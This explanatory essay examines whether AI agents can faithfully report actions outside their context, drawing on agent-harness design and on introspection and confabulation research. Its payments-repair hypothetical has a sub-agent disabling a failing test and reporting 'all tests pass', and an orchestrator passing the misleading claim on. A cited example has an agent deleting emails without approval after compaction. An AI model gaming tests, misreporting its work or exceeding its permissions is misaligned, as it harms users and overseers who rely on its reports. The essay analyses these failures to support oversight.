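# Can an AI system reliably report on actions taken outside its own awareness?

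## How AI agents act, and which actions leave them no record

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, does a task by operating other software. A user might ask it to repair a program, survey a research field or tidy an inbox. The agent then works for minutes or many hours, searching, editing files, running commands and sometimes handing parts of the job to other agents. At the end it writes a message about what it did. That message is a *self-report*, a system's statement about its own actions, states or reasons, and it may be all that a busy user reads.

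The model that writes an agent's report may never have had access to everything the agent did. Here, a system is *aware* of an act if information about the act is available to the process that writes the report. This definition implies nothing about consciousness. An act outside awareness can be ordinary, such as a helper program's unreported change to a file.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The *harness*, software that runs the model's requests and manages the text it reads, makes it part of an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a *tool call*, a request that outside software do something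 and return a result. The harness runs any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes a message instead. Bolin points out that the main product is often the changed code on the user's machine. The closing message ("I added the architecture.md you asked for") signals to the harness that the turn is over.

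Codex sends the whole conversation again with every query because the model keeps no memory between queries. The text a model can read as it writes is its *context window*, which has a limited size. For Anthropic's Claude models, instructions, messages, tool descriptions, tool results and the text being written all count towards that limit, which is as high as a million tokens (word fragments) in some models. The harness can keep an *execution log*, a record of tool calls and results that the model does not write. Unless a tool call fetches that log, the model writes its final report from the context window and the habits it learned in training.

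### A payments repair

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its payments service, which miscalculates some refunds. The agent that takes the request is an *orchestrator*, which delegates part of the work and writes the final report. It starts a *sub-agent*, a separate run of a model with its own context window, and tells it to fix the refund code and get the tests to pass. When one test keeps failing, the sub-agent disables it, runs the others and reports to the orchestrator that all tests pass. The orchestrator then calls a tool that loads the stored payments into the repaired service. The tool cannot read some of the records, so it silently drops them and returns "import completed". The orchestrator tells the company that the service works again and all tests pass.

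| Fact | Where a record exists | Did it reach the orchestrator? |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator delegated the refund code | Orchestrator's context, execution log | Yes |
| The sub-agent disabled a failing test | Sub-agent's transcript, the altered test file | No |
| The sub-agent wrote that all tests pass | Orchestrator's context, execution log | Yes |
| The import tool dropped some records | Only in the data, if someone compares old with new | No |
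| The import tool returned "import completed" | Orchestrator's context, execution log | Yes |
| Why the sub-agent disabled the test | At best partly, in its written reasoning | No |

The report agrees with everything the orchestrator had read. "All tests pass" is true in a narrow sense, since a disabled test cannot fail. But the report is not a *faithful report*, one that matches what was done and does not hide what matters to its reader. The company has lost payment records, and nobody is testing its refund function.

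### How acts escape the reporter

The import tool is the simplest case. A harness passes on only the result that a tool returns, so the model gets no record of anything else the tool did. A tool call can have almost any effect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation broadly enough to cover every model-mediated request that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit information. The harness may have little control over what the tool does after the call. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox, which limits file and network access, covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies, and tools from other servers have to enforce their own limits.

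The execution log does not close this gap, because its entry for the payments import is the same "import completed" that the orchestrator read. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to identify what investigators need to know after a security incident involving an agent. They want records that distinguish between a malfunctioning tool, a wrong choice of tool, wrong arguments and a bad sequence of calls. A log of requests and results should show the choice of tool, the arguments and the sequence, but it can miss a malfunction that returns a normal-looking result.

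Delegating work to sub-agents hides more from the parent agent, by design. In Anthropic's developer kit for Claude agents, each sub-agent starts with a fresh conversation unless the developer or the model asks for a copy of the existing one. The parent sends the sub-agent a single piece of text and gets back only its final message. The sub-agent's tool calls and results stay in its own conversation, so the parent doesn't have to read dozens of files it does not need. The parent may then summarise the final message again for the user, and a sub-agent can start sub-agents of its own. An action by the lowest sub-agent may therefore pass through several summaries, any of which could omit it, before anyone reads about it.

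Anthropic keeps the missing detail in separate sub-agent transcript files. Its harness marks a result as partial when a sub-agent runs out of turns, so that the parent agent does not take unfinished work for finished work, but it adds no such mark when a sub-agent finishes normally and leaves something out. Engineers have also had trouble seeing what agents did. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system in which a lead agent sends out parallel searchers and receives condensed findings. Users complained that the agents missed obvious information, and the engineers could not tell whether bad queries, poor sources or failed tools were to blame until they added full tracing.

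Other events reach the orchestrator but are later removed from its context. When a conversation gets close to filling the context window, the software shortens it, sometimes by deleting old tool results. In Anthropic's *Context editing*, clearing starts by default once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens, keeps the three most recent tool uses, and replaces each deleted result with a placeholder. The calls themselves normally remain, so the model can still see that it ran a command but not what the command returned. The developer's application keeps the full history.

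*Compaction* goes further and replaces the older conversation with a summary, usually written by the same model. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* covers the case where the default summary "drops something a later turn needs" and lets developers write their own instructions for it. The shortened text may not show that anything is missing. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) proposes a different way of managing long sessions, and one of its main objections to compaction is that a reader who has only the summary cannot detect its errors. In Anthropic's client-side version, if compaction starts while a tool's response is still pending, the software removes the call from the history before the model writes the summary, so the summary has no trace of that call. The model is supposed to issue the call again if it still needs it.

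*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured some of what summaries omit when an agent's context is compacted. Agents were tested on ProgramBench, which requires them to rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour under three rules against cheating: no copying of the original, no internet access and no implementation that derives from or wraps the original. On average, the summary lacked about one of these rules after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. When compaction was triggered at 160,000 tokens, the lowest threshold tested, the GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run. In a collection of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

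Task scores barely changed for the models with million-token windows, however early compaction began. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the agent's ability to reread whatever it had saved to disk, whereas a rule that existed only in the conversation was lost permanently. They counted lost rules, not lost memories of actions, so their figures apply to reports only by analogy, though the analogy seems close. An orchestrator can reopen an edited file before it writes its report, but if nobody saved a command's output, only the summary of it remains. A lost rule can also directly make a report wrong. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which the summary omits a condition the user had set and recasts the job as deleting promotional and spam emails. The user tells the agent to continue, and it deletes ten emails without approval. If the agent then reported that it had deleted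 ten unwanted emails as requested, the report would be consistent with everything left in its context.

Some of what an agent does never becomes text. Before producing each token, a model computes a very large set of numbers, its *activations*, and only the chosen token joins the conversation. Later steps can draw on earlier activations, so the model may have some access to them, and researchers have run experiments to find out whether it can report any of this, but it has no written record of them to consult. Many models write out reasoning before they act, which helps to the extent that the reasoning is accurate and survives, but often it does not survive. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that when a conversation moves to a model that cannot read the previous model's reasoning, the service drops those passages without an error and the new model answers without them. A routing program,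 or an automatic fallback after one model refuses a request, can cause such a switch without any action by the developer. The model that writes the final report may then be able to read the earlier commands but none of the reasoning behind them.

Training leaves a similar gap in an AI agent's record of its past. It adjusts the model's weights, but the training examples do not appear in the context window later. Suppose the sub-agent's developer had trained it by rewarding clean test runs. The sub-agent might have picked up a tendency to disable tests that kept failing. The log would show every instance of this habit but not its origin, which the sub-agent could only infer from its own behaviour, much as an outside reader of the log would.

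Inserted text causes the opposite problem, a record of something the model never did. Because a model's past turns are text that the harness sends back, someone else can write them. Developers call this *prefill* when they place words in the model's own turn, and Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it to users of older models as a way to control the format of an answer. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three places where such text can appear, namely the model's reasoning, the opening words of its reply, and a complete earlier turn that it never wrote. Newer Claude models no longer accept a prefilled reply, but Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* notes that developers can still add messages in the model's name elsewhere in a conversation. Text from another source can also end up in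 the record without any intent to deceive. After compaction, the summary can appear in the model's own turn even if a cheaper model wrote it, and after a switch between models, the conversation contains another model's work. An orchestrator that takes over the payments repair halfway might report, in the first person, on commands that a different model issued.

### What was done, who did it, and why

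A report on the payments repair can be right about what was done but wrong about who did it and why. Suppose the orchestrator reports, "I disabled one refund test because it was unreliable." A test was disabled, but the sub-agent disabled it, and the orchestrator only delegated the work. The stated reason may be made up.

Records help with some of these questions more than others. A good log shows most of what an agent did, but not the hidden effects of its tools. Authorship is harder to establish because several parties are involved in an agent's work. Surapani and colleagues separate five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the orchestrator, the sub-agents and the tools. The party that chose an action, the person who requested the task, the software that held the password and the service that received the request may all be different. Pustozerova and colleagues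 add that when something goes wrong, the fault may lie with whoever started the process, the data a sub-agent worked on, a malicious sub-agent or tool, garbled communication between agents, or the way someone set the system up. They would therefore record who delegated what to whom, and under which identity each tool call ran. Even a complete log of this kind contains only the reasons a model wrote down, which may not be the real ones.

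### No record, or a record misreported

If the sub-agent's message had mentioned the disabled refund test and the orchestrator had still reported that all tests pass, the company would have read the same sentence. But the orchestrator would have misreported an act it had a record of, whereas in the original case it had no record. Comparing the report with the events shows only that the report is misleading. To find out which failure occurred, someone has to compare the report with the text that was in the context window when the model wrote it.

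The distinction matters because the two cases need different remedies. If the orchestrator never received the fact, training it to be more honest will not supply it, and the developer has to change what sub-agents and tools send back. If the orchestrator had the fact, more logging will help catch the misreport but will not remove its cause. Controlled tests have measured how often models misreport in this way. Compaction produces mixed cases. An orchestrator may read about the disabled test, then have its context replaced by a summary that omits it. It then has no record of the test when it writes its report, although the developer's application still holds the full history.

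An agent can avoid making a false statement even when it has no record of an action. The orchestrator could have written that the sub-agent reported passing tests and that it had not run them itself, or it could have checked the test file. *Confabulation* is filling such a gap with a sincere but false account, without access to the real cause or event. For a model, "sincere" can mean only that the account does not contradict information it has available. A related concept in criminal law, *automatism*, concerns the act rather than the account of it. It means action without conscious control, which may exclude liability, and courts have had to decide when to believe a defendant who claims it.

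## What a self-report can be based on

After the payments repair, the company might ask the orchestrator which tool loaded the stored payments, whether anyone reviewed the changed test file, and how sure it was when it declared the service fixed. The orchestrator can answer the first question by reading its context window, which still contains the call to the import tool. The context contains nothing about a review of the test file, but the model could still answer "yes" because it learned from its training text that careful engineers review changes to tests. The third question is about the model's internal state as it wrote. To answer from the state itself, the model would need some access to its own activations.

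A self-report can be based on a record, on general beliefs about what one would have done, or on access to one's own internal states. The wording rarely shows which. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and wrote that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. The account is in the first person, as a memory would be, but Comșa and Shanahan think it most likely imitates human descriptions of writing in the training data.

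### What never reached the reporter

Information about an act reaches the reader along a chain. The act leaves a record, some of the record reaches the reporter, and the reporter writes the report. A basic theorem of information theory, the *data processing inequality*, applies to any chain of this kind. Write A for the act, R for the record that reached the reporter and Y for the report. If the act can influence the report only by way of that record, then

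I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; R)

where I is the *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Summarising or reasoning about the record can lose information about the act but cannot add any.

In the payments repair, the orchestrator received the message "all tests pass", as it would have if the sub-agent had fixed the code properly. Its report on the tests would be the same in both cases, apart from random variation in wording. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) derives a matching result for self-assessment. If two situations look identical to an agent, its self-report cannot indicate which one occurred, however honest it is, and the agent can learn of the blind spot only from another agent that can tell the two apart. The limit depends on what the agent has perceived so far. If the orchestrator opens the test file, it can then report the disabled test.

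Asking more agents does not solve the problem if they all rely on the same evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows that any number of reports based on one body of evidence together contain no more information than the evidence itself. A second report can still be useful, since the first may have left something out. Readers of the reports face the same limit. According to *The Compliance Gap* (2026), an auditor who sees only a system's text cannot infer conduct that the text does not reflect, and more attentive raters or better AI judges will not help. The paper treats this as a case of moral hazard, the economic problem of paying someone whose work you cannot observe. Training that rewards a model only for its text has the same weakness.

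A report can be true without carrying any information. If 95% of delegated acts are harmless, an orchestrator that sees none of them and always reports "no harm done" will be right 95% of the time, but the reader learns nothing from its reports. Habit can also make a report true. A model that nearly always reruns the tests after an edit can usually report correctly that it did so, even if it has no record of that run. It will be wrong when it skipped the tests, which is probably the case the reader cares about. The reader may still learn something from a model's general knowledge. If the model has learned that sub-agents of a certain kind often disable tests, it can warn the company how often to expect this, but not whether it happened this time.

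### A worked example

Some invented figures show how much a missing record makes a self-report less reliable. Suppose 5% of delegated acts are harmful. The orchestrator has enough in its context to recognise the harm in 60% of those cases, and it discloses 80% of the harm it could recognise. When it has seen no harm, it still gives a warning 2% of the time. A report without a warning is called "clean".

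Out of 10,000 acts, 500 are harmful. Of these, 300 reach the orchestrator, which discloses 240 and leaves out 60. The other 200 look to it exactly like harmless acts, so it treats them the same way: 4 get a warning by accident and 196 get a clean report. In all, 256 harmful acts have clean reports. The 9,500 harmless acts produce 190 false alarms and 9,310 clean reports. The chance that a clean report conceals harm is therefore

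256 / (256 + 9,310) ≈ 2.7%

A clean report lowers the chance of harm from 5% to 2.7%. A warning raises it to about 56%, because 244 of the 434 warnings concern real harm.

Suppose the orchestrator honestly discloses all 300 harmful acts that reached it. The 196 unseen acts with clean reports remain, so the chance of harm behind a clean report is 196 / (196 + 9,310), or about 2.1%. Eliminating false alarms as well would leave it at about 2.1%, because a clean report would still mean only that the orchestrator had seen no harm. To lower it further, the developer has to improve the orchestrator's access.

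| Harmful acts that reach the orchestrator | Share of those it discloses | Chance of harm after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | (none to disclose) | 5.0% |
| 60% | 80% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 100% | 2.1% |
| 75% | 80% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 100% | 0.5% |

Raising access from 60% to 75% helps about as much here as making the orchestrator perfectly honest. Perfect honesty also helps more as access improves, removing less than a quarter of the remaining risk at 60% access and almost two thirds at 90%.

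The same loss can be measured in bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty. A reader who knows only the 5% rate has about 0.29 bits of uncertainty per act. With the original figures, the orchestrator receives about 0.15 bits of information about harm, and its reports carry about 0.07. Roughly two thirds of the loss therefore occurs before the orchestrator writes its reports.

The example treats all harmful acts alike. If information about the worst ones is the least likely to reach the orchestrator, perhaps because a tool failed without an error message, a clean report is less reassuring than these figures suggest.

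### When a report counts as introspection

An AI system with access to its internal states could report things that no execution log contains. *Introspection* means reporting an internal state based on the state itself, but researchers disagree about what this requires.

Comșa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Their example is *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. A model cannot read this setting directly, but a high temperature tends to make text more erratic, so the model can estimate the temperature from text it has written. Comșa and Shanahan count a correct estimate as a minimal case of introspection. They do not count the commentary on the elephant poem, because they see no sign that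 the model's writing process caused what it wrote about that process.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria, and the temperature estimate would fail one of them.

1. *Accuracy*: the description has to be right. A model that claims knowledge it lacks fails here.
2. *Grounding*: the description has to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model may correctly call itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) only because it learned to in training, without inspecting anything.
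3. *Internality*: the causal influence has to run inside the model and not through text it has already written. A model that rereads its own strange replies and concludes that someone has tricked it into breaking its rules does not meet this criterion. Neither does one that estimates its temperature from its own prose.
4. *Metacognitive representation*: the model has to register the fact about its state internally, before or while it reports it. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The answer "I am thinking about love" may be no more than a stock opening followed by the word the model was already inclined to produce.

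Lindsey tested grounding with *concept injection*, which adds the pattern for a known concept to a model's activations, but found only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

A stricter test is whether the model has *privileged access*, meaning that it knows something about itself that an outsider could not find out just as well. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with hunger, which other people have to infer from your face, your words or measurements of your body. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that the lightweight definition ignores this difference. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person wakes up, is shown the thermometer and correctly says that they have a fever, the lightweight definition counts this as introspection. Song and colleagues instead require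 a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They reason that there is otherwise little point in asking the model.

In one study, four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families each wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at sampling temperatures from 0 to 2, then judged whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, so they seem to have based their answers on the style they had been told to use. In a second study, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence, and accuracy was no better than chance.

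A model might detect one of its own states internally, as Lindsey requires, and still fail Song and colleagues' test because an external probe could read the same state from its activations equally well with little compute. For oversight, the comparison with the probe seems more useful, because a developer can use it to decide whether to ask the model about a state or measure that state directly.

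Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access is not enough for introspection in the strong sense. A model uses its hidden states for everything it does, including labelling a film review as negative, which nobody considers introspection. Strong introspection, as they define it, is a second-order process, meaning a computation about another of the model's own computations. Such a process should have its own failures, such as misjudged confidence in a correct answer. They argue that establishing it requires evidence about the mechanism as well as behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook, describes the evidence as mixed even for privileged access.

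### Philosophical accounts of self-knowledge

These definitions have an older dispute behind them, about how people know their own minds. Armstrong (1968), in the chapter *Introspection*, defends the idea of an inner sense, describing introspection as "a self-scanning process in the brain". He argues that the scan must be distinct from the state it scans, because a state cannot observe itself. The scan can therefore go wrong, as when someone mistakes fear for anger. This account does not rule out a machine that introspects, but the machine would need a process that monitors its other processes with some reliability, which is close to what Singh and colleagues are looking for. Such a scanner in the orchestrator would detect only the orchestrator's own states. The sub-agent disabled the test in a separate run, so even flawless introspection by the orchestrator would not reveal it.

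Other philosophers doubt that people have an inner sense for their beliefs and intentions. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, compares four accounts and defends the view that we learn our own attitudes by applying to ourselves the faculty we use to read other people. A later summary, *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (Carruthers, 2011), adds that we have some evidence about ourselves that others lack, such as inner speech and mental images, but have to interpret it much as we interpret what others say.

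Carruthers's main evidence is that people confabulate about their current thoughts. In one type of experiment, students who oppose a rise in tuition fees write an essay in favour of it. Those who believe they chose freely to write it afterwards report much weaker opposition, while those who believe they had little choice report the same attitude as before. Carruthers explains that the free choosers feel bad about what they have done and pick the answer that makes it look less bad. If they could directly observe their unchanged belief, they would know they were lying and should feel worse. Instead, their discomfort goes away.

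Defenders of direct access can reply that people use both methods, sometimes observing their thoughts and sometimes interpreting them. Carruthers answers that no existing explanation of when people use each method fits the data. A commentary published with his essay objects that I can infer my belief from the inner words "fees should not rise" only if I know that my inner speech usually matches my beliefs. It is hard to see how I could have checked that without some direct access to those beliefs. Even the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose work on mistaken self-explanation supports the interpretive view, thought people could know their attitudes and sensations with near certainty. They thought people could not observe the causes of their behaviour.

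A third view, *transparency*, holds that we often learn what we believe by looking at the world. Asked whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider world affairs, not your own mind. The philosopher Alex Byrne draws a rule from this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) states as "If P, believe that you believe that P." Byrne points out in *Introspection and Evidence* that the rule works even when P is false, because anyone who reasons from P already believes it. An orchestrator that followed the rule could wrongly conclude that the tests pass and correctly report that it believes so, but the report would be misleading about the refund code.

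Byrne also distinguishes *peculiar access*, a method that works only in one's own case, from *privileged access*, which makes beliefs about oneself more likely to be knowledge than beliefs about others. A method can use no outside evidence and still be unreliable. For example, a clairvoyant's predictions about horse races might pop into his head and mostly be wrong. Similarly, a model's reports could draw on its activations and still be unreliable.

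More than one of these accounts may be correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is implausible that any single method explains all self-knowledge. That may well also hold for a model that can read its context, draw on general knowledge and perhaps detect some of its own states.

### Reports based on public text

Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* argues that models' apparent self-reports rest on the wrong kind of information. If I feel hungry, I may be wrong about what I am feeling, but I can hardly wonder whether the hungry person is me. Philosophers call this *immunity to error through misidentification*, and Zakharova takes it to be a mark of genuine introspection. The temperature estimate lacks this immunity because the model bases it on its own text, and a user or another model could read the same text and draw the same conclusion. Similarly, a person might reread a paragraph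 they wrote and judge from its style that the writer was anxious. They may be right, but they could judge a stranger's paragraph the same way. An orchestrator that takes over a job halfway through makes an error of misidentification if it reports another model's commands as its own.

Zakharova further argues that current models have no persistent subject whose states a report could describe, because a stored conversation does not provide the psychological continuity that a person has. She also argues that self-monitoring alone is too common to count as introspection, since a smart heating system monitors its rooms and sends updates to its owner's phone. Both objections bear on whether a model has a mind to introspect on. They matter less to a company that wants to know what happened to its payment records, because a system's reports can be worth reading even if it does not introspect, as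 the heating system's updates are.

An inferred report can be useful in the same way. Lindsey does not count inference from a model's own outputs as introspection but calls it "important and useful in practice". Singh and colleagues consider inferential self-knowledge comparatively easy to achieve, which is a drawback for a theory of introspection but hardly one for a developer. If Carruthers is right, people's reports of their own beliefs are inferences too, and he accepts that these are generally reliable. An orchestrator that rereads forty tool calls and concludes that it probably missed a file has done work that a human reviewer would otherwise have to do.

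As Song and colleagues point out, the drawback of relying on such reports is that they are no different in practice from an outside evaluator's. They deserve about as much trust as a competent stranger's reading of the same material, and where the material has a gap, both the model and the stranger can only guess. A report is easier to use if it states its basis. A model could write "I reran the tests" on the same evidence as "I usually rerun the tests, but I can find no record of doing so here," but only the fuller version lets the company know what to check.

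## Experiments on people who explain actions they did not track

Psychologists have long tested people's self-reports by controlling the cause of an action and then asking the person to explain it. Because the researchers know the cause, they can check the explanation. In some of these experiments, people know what they did but not why. In others, they are wrong about which option they chose, or about whether they or someone else acted.

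### Causes that people could not name

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. They cite a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of poles, clamps and extension cords and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart to reach one while holding the other. People easily found three solutions, such as lengthening one cord, but most could not find a fourth. After several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging while wandering around the room. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other.

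When Maier asked how the idea had come to them, people gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord, and even they may not have remembered its effect. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

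People may find spatial reasoning especially hard to put into words, so Nisbett and Wilson also ran studies with verbal material. In one, 81 male students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to bring a particular answer to mind later. The pair "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such pairs doubled the average frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they had no record of the link between the pairs and their answers, and almost never gave a pair as a reason. They explained instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

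When Nisbett and Wilson asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. To check these reports, they divided the number of students who reported an influence from each pair by the estimated number it had influenced. Accurate reports would have given a ratio close to 100% for every pair, but the ratios ranged from 0 to 244%. Some pairs had an effect that nobody reported, while for others more than twice as many students reported an effect as had probably experienced one.

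Shoppers made a similar mistake when explaining their choice among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Asked which was the best quality, 52 passers-by chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In another study, people named a cause that had no detectable effect. 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

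Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, but they admit that their own predictions about which causes would matter were no better than the participants' reports. They also concede that some shoppers may have knowingly denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The study cannot distinguish those shoppers from ones who confabulated.

### The observer control

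Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer "why" questions by judging which causes are plausible, much as they would for a stranger. If so, an outsider who only hears the situation described should give similar answers. Nisbett and Wilson described the word-pair study to observers who had not taken part and asked how likely each pair was to affect each answer. The observers' guesses correlated with the participants' reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the word pairs' true effects.

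Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran a more elaborate test in which women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive. The table shows correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

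| Rating | Participants' reports and true effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants could describe the influences on their intelligence ratings very accurately, because most people believe that good credentials suggest intelligence. Observers could too, with a correlation of 0.98. Both groups did badly on the other three ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct explanation shows awareness only if it is a "verbal report which exceeds in accuracy that obtained from observers". Song and colleagues set a similar test for introspection in AI systems.

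Nisbett and Wilson also tried to explain why a guess can feel like a memory. They suggested that people feel certain when there are only a few possible causes, all noticeable and plausible, whether or not any of them had an effect. They acknowledged relying on introspection for this suggestion. People also get little feedback that would correct them. An insomniac who blames stress can always find something stressful, and if he sleeps well during a very stressful week, he can conclude that the stress exhausted him.

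The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and his colleagues had used inappropriate statistical tests in several studies. They reanalysed the data from the job-applicant study and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their mental processes. The correlations in the table come from group averages for five factors. With so few points, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with a true value between about −0.86 and 0.90. Averages can also hide individuals who knew quite well what had influenced them. The close match between participants and observers on all four ratings is harder to dismiss, but it shows only that their average beliefs were similar.

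The design is also weak because the "true effect" of the spilled coffee is a difference between two groups of readers, and each participant read only one version of the file. A participant may have known what she was thinking as she read about the coffee without knowing how she would have rated the applicant otherwise. Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the "processes" that people supposedly cannot report, and recommended studying when people have access. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) describe in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* how research comparing participants with observers then stalled because nobody could separate all the possible influences on a report.

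### Split-brain patients

Some patients have explained actions that began in a part of the brain with no direct link to speech. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left half controls speech.

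In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient, known as P.S., two pictures at once. His left hemisphere saw a chicken claw and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. They then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel, which could be used to clear the snow. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His speaking hemisphere could see which picture his left hand had chosen but apparently had no information about the snow. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of behaviour after the fact. An orchestrator is in a similar position when it sees a sub-agent's result and supplies a reason for it.

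Later research has cast doubt on how completely the operation divides the brain. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could indicate, aloud or with either hand, whether an object had appeared anywhere in their visual field and where it was, but could not compare objects on opposite sides. Gazzaniga and others replied that one hemisphere can pick up cues from movements the other controls, and that each has some control over the hand on its own side. Split-brain studies also involve very few patients, whose brains may have reorganised after years of epilepsy.

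If some information can cross between the hemispheres, P.S.'s speaking hemisphere may have received some about the snow. He still gave a fluent explanation that didn't mention the snow. Doubts about how separate the hemispheres are therefore weaken the claim that he had no access to the real cause more than they weaken the claim that his explanation was wrong.

### Choice blindness

Nisbett and Wilson's methods could show that a group's explanations were wrong, but rarely that a particular person's explanation was. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) solved this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. Three times per person,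 he secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead.

Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26%. They detected swaps between dissimilar faces no better than swaps between similar ones. The researchers call this failure to notice swaps *choice blindness*. In later experiments by the same group, people tasted jams or smelled teas, then explained their preference after the researchers had secretly swapped the samples. They detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

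Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which followed a swap, and found no difference between explanations of real and swapped choices. Some participants cited a feature that only the substituted face had, which could not have been a reason for their original choice. A few explanations fitted only the original face, so some information about the original choice had evidently survived. For example, one participant praised a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a woman who looked solemn. In the 2006 study, 80 people detected 27.5% of swaps, and a computer analysis of their wording found very few differences between 163 explanations of swapped choices and 228 of real ones.

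Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, the results cast suspicion on explanations of real choices too. But the two sets of explanations would also sound alike if people remembered their real reasons and could improvise equally convincing ones when needed. A participant holding a photograph can easily find something attractive in it. The safer conclusion is that a listener cannot tell from the wording which explanations are made up.

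In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with 30 students but added a guided interview after one of each student's three swapped choices. The interviewer returned the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student relive the moment of choosing, asking what they had looked at first and what happened next. The interviewer never asked "why" and avoided suggesting anything about the faces. The student then turned the photograph over. Students detected 20 of 25 swaps after these interviews (80%), compared with 16 of 48 (33%) after the usual question.

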